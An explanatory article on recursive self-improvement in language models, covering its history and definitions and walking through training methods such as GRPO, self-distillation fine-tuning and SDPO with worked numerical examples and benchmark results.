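# Recursive self-improvement and continual learning in language models: self-distillation, self-play and rewards without verifiers

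## What recursive self-improvement means and how language models are trained

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself and each gain makes it better at producing further gains. The idea is more than sixty years old, but for most of that time it was speculation, because no program could do useful work on its own design. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now write training data, set and grade problems, and edit the software that runs them. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on such methods. About 74% of them date from 2026, although the search favoured recent work.

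### Good's argument and the word "recursive"

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The better-known version comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reprints the key passage, which runs roughly as follows:

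- An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
- Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
- An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

The last step is the weak point. A machine that designs better than people do may not be able to design something better than itself, and even if it can, the next improvement may be harder. Whether gains speed up or taper off depends on how quickly improvements get harder compared with how quickly the ability to make them grows.

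Good did not use the term "recursive self-improvement". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with establishing its meaning in the 2000s as self-improvement that increases a system's ability to improve, rather than its performance on tasks. A model that practises arithmetic and gets better at it has improved itself, but the improvement is recursive only if the model also gets better at designing practice. In the same period, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the strictest form of the idea, the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial.

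*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the distinction measurable. A system achieves a "recursive gain" if the successor it helps to build needs less work to make the next improvement of similar size, or makes a bigger improvement with the same resources. The paper counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if these gains continue from one generation of systems to the next.

### Competing definitions

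AI companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different things. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others mean AI that does the work fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out in the same article that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, which already meets the looser definition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strict definition, a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree, using phrases such as "progress toward RSI" and "full RSI".

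Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes "weak recursion" from "strong recursion". In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as iron tools were in making iron. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and execute the development of its successor on its own, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. The essay finds almost no evidence of strong recursion at AI companies but ample evidence of weak recursion, including in a November 2026 study of Anthropic by the evaluation nonprofit METR. A preprint from Chinese researchers, summarised in UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a scale that runs from development under human control to systems that improve their own process of improvement.

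These schemes mostly sort systems by how much of the work humans still do, which is a separate question from whether improvements lead to further improvements. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that this feedback can run through a combination of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, without any single program rewriting itself. A rising share of work done by AI does not by itself demonstrate a sustained feedback process. The paper reserves the phrase "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for cases with limited human direction.

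The definition of recursive self-improvement matters in practice. Ta Nea's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek newspaper article that draws on Reuters, reports that Anthropic will wait two weeks before using any new advanced model to create successors. That rule covers much assistance that does not meet Anthropic's own definition.

### Three questions to ask of any case

Since the label settles so little, it is more useful to ask the same things of every system that someone calls self-improving:

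1. What does the system change: its weights, its training data, its evaluator or its harness?
2. What signal shows that the change is an improvement?
3. Does the change make the system better at producing the next change?

The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine its output. The harness is the surrounding prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn the model into an agent, meaning a system that takes actions and reacts to the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". A person can read and undo an edit to the harness, but a change to billions of weights is much harder to inspect. The evaluator is whatever assigns a quality score to an output.

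Chen and colleagues distinguish two sources of the signal for self-improvement, verifiers and judges. A verifier, such as a proof checker, guarantees that what it accepts is correct in the respect it checks, while a judge, usually another language model, gives no such guarantee. They rank signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's own assessment of itself at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked signals. In their words, "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". They also draw the boundary of recursive self-improvement in an unusual place, calling it open-ended only when a system also modifies its own criteria of improvement and no fixed outside standard remains.

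The question about the next change is the hardest to answer, because rising scores look the same either way. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on robots and other embodied systems, gives a clean test. Let a procedure $P$ turn a learner $L$ into a new learner $L'$ on a fixed budget, and let $J$ measure performance. The system acts better if

$$J(L') > J(L).$$

To show that a new procedure $P'$ teaches better, one has to run both procedures from a common starting learner $L_0$ with matched resources, and find that

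$$J(P'(L_0)) > J(P(L_0)).$$

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, 50% after one round of self-training and 60% after another. Running the same training procedure twice could have produced those gains. To check whether a revised procedure is better, researchers can run both versions from the 40% model. If the old one again reaches 50% and the revised one reaches 55% with the same amount of compute, the procedure itself has improved.

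The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that improved itself, but without any evidence of recursion. Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave the 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, graded answers on practice maths problems, and a Python workspace with the training tools switched off. The model could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it, and the signal was accuracy on problems with known answers. Its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had never seen. Each session started again from the original weights, and no edit built on an earlier one. The result has not been peer-reviewed.

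The same article mentions an experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which GPT-6 Astra, a large model, changed 0.016% of the weights of a small one. The small model's score on a 500-problem maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. This counts as *self*-improvement only if both models are treated as one system. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) avoids this problem by using "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process of improvement refers back to itself, whichever model makes the changes.

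### Learning from examples and from a teacher

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sampling one token after another produces an answer. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs given an input, and they call one complete output a rollout. Initial training on a large body of text sets the model's weights, and the methods described below then adjust them.

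Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good answers. For each token of the answer, training adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable given everything before it. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the next token in the example is "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss on that token is 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69.

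Distillation replaces the written example with a teacher model. In the simplest version, the student learns to copy text that the teacher wrote. In another version, the student matches the teacher's probabilities at every position, learning for example that "Paris" should get a probability of 0.7, "Lyon" 0.2 and everything else very little. These probabilities give the student far more information than the correct token alone. When the teacher is a copy of the student, the method is called self-distillation. It is useful only if the teacher copy has some advantage, such as a worked solution in its prompt that the student cannot see.

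Matching probabilities requires a measure of mismatch, and the usual one is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is zero when the two distributions match and grows as $Q$ assigns lower probability to outcomes that are likely under $P$. For example, if $P$ assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two tokens and $Q$ assigns 0.5 to each, the divergence is $0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4$, or about 0.19. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.22. Because the measure is not symmetric, it matters whether the teacher or the student comes first.

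The source of the training text also matters. Training is on-policy when it uses the current model's rollouts, and off-policy when the text comes from another source, such as a human or a different model. For example, a model might often drop a minus sign halfway through a calculation. A textbook solution, which is off-policy text, never contains this mistake, so it gives the model no practice in noticing it. On-policy training uses attempts in which the model makes the mistake, so it can correct the mistake at the step where it occurs.

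### Reinforcement learning and one GRPO update

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so the model needs no example answer to imitate. When the reward is verifiable, a program computes the score, for example by running a test suite or checking whether a number matches the correct one. A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model. Older methods trained a second network to predict how well an attempt would score. GRPO instead samples a group of attempts at the same prompt. *DeepDiver* (2025) explains that it uses their average reward as the baseline for judging each one.

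Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" The answer is 408. The model samples four rollouts, which end in 408, 398, 418 and 408, and the checking program returns the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. GRPO then computes an "advantage" for each rollout:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A correct rollout gets $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = +1$ and a wrong one gets $(0 - 0.5)/0.5 = -1$. The four advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

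When a rollout gets a single reward at the end, each of its tokens receives the rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the other two. This is crude, because if the fourth rollout reached 408 through two errors that cancelled out, GRPO reinforces the errors too.

GRPO limits the size of each update in two ways. It uses clipping, typically with a limit of 20%, so if a token in a successful rollout had probability 0.10 when it was sampled, the objective stops rewarding further increases once that probability reaches 0.12. It also penalizes KL divergence from a reference model, which is typically the initial base model or the fine-tuned one, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). In practice, GRPO is only approximately on-policy because the rollouts come from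 a slightly older copy of the policy. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how the algorithm reweights these rollouts to approximate rollouts from the current policy.

If all four rollouts are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A system that sets its own problems therefore needs ones that the model sometimes solves. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to rare successes. With one success in eight attempts, the correct rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65, compared with +1 in the example above. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports a proposal to drop the division for this reason, and notes that doing so puts less weight on hard questions with a few correct answers, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

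### Forgetting, pass@k and what a deployed model keeps

All these methods change the same weights that store the model's other abilities. Training on something new can therefore erase earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a model on medical questions and tests only those might see its score rise from 60% to 75% without noticing that it now solves 50% of programming tasks, down from 70%.

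The way successes are counted can also mislead. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in 20% of independent attempts, its pass@1 is 0.2 and its pass@10 is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, about 0.89. Now suppose there are two such problems, and training raises the success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 0.2 to 0.45, while average pass@10 falls from 0.89 to 0.5. The model is now right more often on average, but it can solve only one of the two problems. A gain in pass@1 alone therefore doesn't show whether training taught the model something new or made it more likely to give answers it could already find.

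Continual learning means acquiring new skills or knowledge one after another without losing earlier ones. It matters for recursive self-improvement because a gain that is lost cannot help produce the next one. Developers normally keep a model's weights fixed after deployment, so if an agent spends an afternoon working out why a program keeps crashing, its findings stay in its context (the text it can currently read) or in external memory, such as a file of notes. Without the notes, the agent starts its next session without those findings.

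Updating a model's weights can be expensive, and the results are mixed. Inc. Russia reported on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology. One language model writes news articles, questions and sample answers about new events, and another model trains on them. On a test built from fictional events of the 2030s, Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of questions correctly with Synapse and 53.73% with an alternative method. The updated models were sometimes worse at reproducing exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, for which searching an external database still worked better.

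## Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning and learning without forgetting

Developers usually teach a model from examples with supervised fine-tuning, which is off-policy and often erases earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning is on-policy and tends to erase less, but it needs a reward, and many tasks have good examples and no reward. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), a method for training on-policy from examples alone.

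SDFT relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from an example in its prompt without changing its weights. A model that gets a question wrong can often answer it correctly when the prompt includes an expert's answer as an example. SDFT trains the model to respond as if the example were in the prompt, even when it isn't.

### One training step

The training data consist of questions, each paired with a demonstration, which is an expert response to that question. A training step goes as follows:

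1. The student, which is the current model, receives only the question and samples an answer.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, receives the question and the demonstration, with an instruction to give "a response of your own, including the thinking process".
3. The teacher does not write an answer. At each position in the student's answer, it computes probabilities for the next token, given the demonstration and everything the student has written so far.
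4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at every position.

The training is on-policy because the student writes the text. The teacher's probabilities therefore also cover the student's mistakes, which the demonstration does not contain.

Write $x$ for the question, $c$ for the demonstration and $y$ for the sampled answer. The student is $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, and the teacher is $\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)$. The loss is the KL divergence from student to teacher:

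$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right]$$

The training code compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary at each position and adds up the results. This ignores the effect of an early token on later ones, so the gradient is biased. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried an unbiased version, which needed more computation and brought no measurable gain.

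Suppose only two tokens are plausible at some position. The student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence at this position is

$$0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln \frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx -0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. If an update moves the student's probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence falls to about 0.15. Supervised fine-tuning would instead push the probability of whichever token appears in the demonstration towards 1, even if the other token is a reasonable choice.

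The derivation puts the student distribution first in the divergence, but Shenfeld and colleagues report that putting the teacher first worked best in practice. In this example, the teacher-first order gives a divergence of 0.23. Their appendix nevertheless gives the gradient for the student-first loss. Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026) write the SDFT loss with the teacher first in their follow-up paper, *iSDFT*. The student writes the text with either order, so the training remains on-policy.

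### Updating the teacher

The teacher has to change during training, but not too quickly. Shenfeld and colleagues found that with a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher, training was stable but results were worse, because the teacher did not benefit from what the student had learned. Using the current student as its own teacher made training unstable, since small random changes fed back into the next target and grew.

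Their solution is an exponential moving average. After each step, the teacher's weights $\phi$ move a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the student's:

$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\theta + (1 - \alpha)\phi$$

The experiments used values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.02$, if a weight is 1.00 in the teacher and 1.10 in the student, one update moves the teacher's weight to 1.002. The teacher therefore follows lasting changes in the student and smooths out brief ones.

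### Reinforcement learning with an implicit reward

SDFT has no explicit reward, but its authors show that one can read it as reinforcement learning with a hidden one. They start from a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which each update maximizes the reward $r$ minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the current policy $\pi_k$. The best next policy is then

$$\pi^*_{k+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_k(y \mid x) \exp\big(r(y, x)/\beta\big)$$

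Usually the reward is known and the best next policy is not. But the equation also works in reverse. Anyone who knew the best next policy could recover the reward, up to a constant, from how much more probable that policy makes each answer. SDFT uses the teacher as a stand-in for the best next policy, which gives

$$r(y, x, c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x)$$

An answer gets a positive reward if the demonstration makes it more probable. In the two-token example, the first token's reward is $\ln(0.9/0.6) \approx +0.41$ and the second's is $\ln(0.1/0.4) \approx -1.39$. The average reward, weighted by the student's own probabilities, is −0.31. This is the KL divergence with its sign reversed, so raising the average reward is the same as reducing the divergence. The equivalence holds for the student-first loss, but not strictly for the teacher-first version that worked best.

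The argument assumes that, through in-context learning, a model with a demonstration in its prompt behaves roughly like the best next policy. This prompted model, the teacher, must therefore give good answers and stay close to the current model. The authors tested both conditions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on ToolAlpaca, a dataset in which the model must choose the right call to a software tool. The model solved 42% of the examples without demonstrations and 100% with them. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model after supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

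The teacher could have scored 100% just by copying, because each demonstration contains the answer to the question. To address this, the researchers read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and judged the reasoning valid in all of them. That is reasonable evidence for one task, but it does not show that the assumption holds for demonstrations the model barely understands.

### Learning new skills

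In the main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three skills: undergraduate-level chemistry questions, tool use with ToolAlpaca, and medical reasoning. They measured forgetting with six older benchmarks, which cover common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

They compared SDFT with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, "re-invocation" and DFT. Re-invocation follows supervised fine-tuning with a repair stage, in which the model learns from its original version on general prompts. DFT reweights a fixed set of examples so that they act more like on-policy samples. Each cell below gives accuracy on the new skill, then the average on the six older benchmarks, in per cent.

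| Method | Chemistry | Tool use | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning + re-invocation | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT did best on every new skill, and its average score on the older benchmarks fell by at most one point. Some individual scores changed more. After chemistry training with SDFT, the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 74.3% to 66.8%, while the programming score rose by about three points. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the IFEval score to 35.3%.

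The Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning experiments used settings chosen for each method by accuracy on the new skill. This may make supervised fine-tuning look worse than it has to, because a lower learning rate usually causes less forgetting. But *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found in separate experiments that low rates also kept supervised fine-tuning from reaching the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training.

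SDFT also achieved higher pass@k than both the original model and supervised fine-tuning for k up to 128. This advantage did not shrink as the number of attempts grew, which suggests that the model learned to solve new problems.

Another test used Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. The medical demonstrations contained no reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on them shortened the model's responses from an average of 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, responses averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%. The SDFT teacher is also a reasoning model, so it gives reasoning a higher probability even when the demonstration is brief.

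### Learning new facts

To test whether SDFT can add knowledge, Shenfeld and colleagues collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about the articles, and GPT-5-mini graded the trained models.

| Method | All details correct | Correct but possibly incomplete | Indirect questions |
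|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The indirect questions required facts from the articles without referring to them directly, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025. SDFT's lead over supervised fine-tuning was largest on these questions, which suggests that the model could use the new facts and had not just memorized answers. A model that could look up the right article did slightly better than SDFT without any fine-tuning.

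The student's accuracy depended heavily on what the teacher's prompt contained. The student got 89% of questions fully right when the prompt included both the article and the answer, 75% when it included only the article, and less when it included only the answer.

### Several skills in a row

The experiment closest to continual learning trained one model on the three skills one after another. With SDFT, the model improved at each new skill and kept the earlier ones. With supervised fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped soon after training moved to the next. Three skills is a short sequence, and the paper acknowledges that SDFT still causes some forgetting.

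*Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) used SDFT to restore a skill that a model had lost. Accuracy on science questions had fallen to about 56%, and SDFT brought it back to 62.5% while tool use stayed at 68.7%. Supervised fine-tuning brought science accuracy to a similar 62.9%. Replay, which mixes in old training data, raised it further, to 66.2%, but left tool use lower, at 66.3%.

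Khamis and colleagues argue that SDFT does not limit gradual drift. Every update pulls the student toward the teacher's full distribution, however far away it is, and many small steps can add up to a large change. Their variant, iSDFT, uses a target between the two distributions and adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the two-token example, a target halfway along their path would give the first token a probability of about 0.79 instead of 0.9. On the six older benchmarks, 73% of iSDFT's scores stayed within half a point of the original model's, compared with 52% for the best competing method. iSDFT also matched or beat SDFT on the new task in all eight combinations of model and task.

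### Model size and cost

SDFT needs a model that is already good at learning from its context. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse with SDFT than with supervised fine-tuning. The 7-billion model did four points better with SDFT, and the 14-billion model did seven points better. Shenfeld and colleagues expect the advantage to keep growing with size, but three models from one family, tested on one task, are weak evidence for that.

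The method also took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long as supervised fine-tuning, because the student has to write an answer to every training question. It needs only one rollout per question, fewer than GRPO, which needs a group.

SDFT is poorly suited to large changes in how a model writes. Using it to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step proved difficult. Student models also copied odd phrasing from their teachers, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when the prompt included no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly solved this, although the paper describes the fix as a heuristic.

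### Why on-policy training might forget less

SDFT might get these results only because it has a good teacher. A tool-use experiment tested this by training students on a fixed set of answers from the same teacher. They did better than students trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning but worse than those trained with SDFT, so on-policy training also contributes to the results.

In an earlier paper, *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. They measure this distance as the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one on prompts from the new task, so a developer can compute it without data from old tasks. Many policies can solve a new task, and the paper claims that on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original.

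A small experiment illustrates the idea. Researchers trained a simple network to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten one, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct labels for a picture of a 4. Suppose the network initially gives each even label a probability of 0.16 and each odd label 0.04 for that picture. Reinforcement learning rewards every even label, so the network can solve the task by raising each of them to 0.20. The KL divergence from this new distribution to the original one is $\ln(0.20/0.16) \approx 0.22$. Supervised fine-tuning on data that label every even digit "0" also solves the task, but it moves all the probability to one label, for a divergence of $\ln(1/0.16) \approx 1.83$.

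The researchers measured forgetting by testing the same network on classifying pictures of clothing, which it had also learned to do. Across training methods and settings, the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. The researchers also worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that on-policy training reduces forgetting because it keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and that well-chosen off-policy data can do the same.

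The researchers trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen language model on maths, chemistry and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. They left out the usual KL penalty, so the objective had no explicit term to keep the model close to its starting point. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss of other abilities, while supervised fine-tuning improved it but weakened old abilities. A robot-control model showed the same difference. The link between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker in language models, however, with KL divergence explaining 71% of the variation in forgetting.

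Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it learns from wrong answers. To separate this effect from that of training on the model's own text, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry questions. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while an off-policy method that learned from both correct and incorrect answers behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. Training on the model's own text therefore mattered more than learning from wrong answers.

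*RL's Razor* also proves that on-policy reinforcement learning reaches the correct policy closest to the original, but only under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. The proof defines closeness by the divergence from the new policy to the original, whereas the divergence in the opposite direction was the best predictor of forgetting. The paper acknowledges that it cannot explain why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities, and its experiments did not include the largest models.

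Other researchers have confirmed that on-policy training forgets less, but their evidence for the KL explanation is mixed. Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. When they taught Llama 3.1 8B an arithmetic game, supervised fine-tuning raised its score by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4. GRPO raised the score by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. Generating fresh samples at the start of each pass through the data was enough to prevent most forgetting, which would reduce the compute needed for on-policy training. But KL divergence did not always predict forgetting in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate link between KL divergence and forgetting on one dataset and often the reverse on another, with only six data points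 for each comparison.

Chen and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the direction of the KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning spreads probability to cover every example and can take it from old behaviour. Reinforcement learning concentrates on answers that already work and can leave the rest alone. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows this effect in a simplified model, where supervised fine-tuning on new data alone eventually removes the old behaviour completely. If old samples make up 10% of the data, the model keeps 10% of the old behaviour. This explanation fits SDFT less well, because SDFT worked best with the teacher-first loss, which has the same direction as supervised fine-tuning.

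*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) presents a theory specific to self-distillation. It models reasoning as a path through a graph, with many routine steps and a few difficult ones. Self-distillation with a hint about the difficult steps changes the model only at those steps, whereas supervised fine-tuning changes it along the entire path and can overwrite routine steps that other tasks share. The proof relies on the strong assumption that different tasks never conflict at the difficult steps.

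On-policy training does not always prevent forgetting either. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with a related form of self-distillation can forget more than models trained with GRPO.

### What still comes from outside

SDFT needs no reward function, verifier or larger teacher model during training, but it needs a demonstration for every question. GPT-4o wrote up to eight answers to each chemistry question, and the researchers kept one that matched the known correct answer. The tool-use demonstrations came with the dataset. People wrote the disaster articles, and GPT-5 wrote the questions and answers about them. In each case, the new information came from people or another model, and SDFT helped the model being trained learn it with little forgetting. SEAL, by contrast, trains a model to write its own training data.

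SDFT has a small feedback loop because the teacher improves along with the student, and freezing the teacher gives worse results. That alone does not make the method recursive, and the experiments measure what the model can do after training, not how well it learns from the next set of demonstrations. The results on model size suggest that better in-context learning makes a better teacher. If SDFT improved that ability, the model would learn more from the same examples in later rounds. Learning from flawed demonstrations or ordinary user conversations is left to future work, so someone still has to supply good answers.

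## Self-distillation from feedback and worked solutions

SDFT needs an expert answer to every training question. Many tasks have no such answers but return text, such as an error message, when an attempt fails. GRPO reduces that text to a single number. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which learns from the text itself. The model attempts a problem as the student, and a copy of the model with the feedback in its prompt acts as the teacher. Researchers call the feedback privileged context because the student never receives it.

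### Finding the mistake in a failed program

Take a task that asks for a Python function returning the whole numbers from 1 up to, but not including, n. The model writes:

```python
def numbers(n):
    return list(range(1, n + 1))
```

The program's only mistake is the `+ 1`. Python's `range` stops one short of its second argument, so with the `+ 1`, `numbers(3)` returns 1, 2 and 3. The program fails the test because the test expects 1 and 2.

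With GRPO, the program gets a reward of 0. If one of the three other attempts passes, the mean reward is 0.25 and each failed attempt gets an advantage of about −0.58. The same advantage applies to every token in the attempt, so the update makes `def` and `return` less likely along with `+ 1`. If all four attempts fail, there is no update.

An SDPO step uses the same attempts differently:

1. The model samples several answers to a question, and a program runs them.
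2. The teacher's prompt contains the question and the feedback. The feedback can be the output of the failed run, a successful answer from the same group, or both.
3. As in SDFT, the teacher scores the failed answer token by token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Write $x$ for the question, $f$ for the feedback and $y_{<t}$ for the answer up to position $t$. Each candidate next token $v$ then has its own advantage:

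$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This is SDFT's implicit reward, with feedback in place of a demonstration. Suppose that after `range(1, n` the student gives `+` a probability of 0.8 and the closing bracket 0.2. With the failed test in its prompt, the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The advantages are $\ln(0.1/0.8) \approx -2.08$ for `+` and $\ln(0.9/0.2) \approx +1.50$ for the bracket, which the student did not write. At `def`, the teacher and student agree, so the advantage is close to zero.

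Hübotter and colleagues show almost the same case with Qwen3-8B, where the feedback was just "Don't include n." The teacher's predictions differed from the student's mainly at the tokens that had to change, even though the teacher's prompt contained no correct program. Scoring an existing answer is much faster than writing one, so SDPO takes only slightly longer per step than GRPO.

### What SDPO gained

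The main experiment used 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while an improved version of GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generations. The SDPO-trained model also outscored Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5% on the public leaderboard, but that comparison is uneven because Qwen was trained on the same problems it was scored on. Training used a random half of each problem's test cases, and the final score used all of them.

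To find out where the gain came from, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, leaving one number per answer as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the feedback text helps by itself. Using a separate advantage for each token improved the result further.

The student's score also depended on what feedback the teacher received. After 60 steps, the student reached 39.9% when the teacher received only the program's output, 42.6% with only a successful answer from the group, and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt lowered the result to 44.5%, because the teacher then stayed too close to that attempt.

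SDPO can also run without error messages, by using successful answers as feedback on failed ones. It averaged about 70% across four science subjects and tool use with two models after five hours of training, compared with about 67% for GRPO. Much of the difference came from chemistry with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, where SDPO reached 80.0% and the better of two GRPO versions reached 57.5%. GRPO scored higher on biology with both models.

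In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on one hard problem at a time, using nine problems on which its pass@64 was below 3%. GRPO learns nothing from such a problem until an attempt succeeds, whereas SDPO can learn from the errors. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO had a 53.2% chance of finding a solution, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the original model and 35.6% for a long conversation with the feedback in the prompt. The researchers excluded problems that none of the three methods solved. On most of the hard problems, the initial teacher never produced a correct answer, but its token probabilities were still useful.

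SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, but it did worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. A weighted mix of the SDPO and GRPO advantages helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one. People still supply the tests that produce the feedback.

### A teacher with the worked solution

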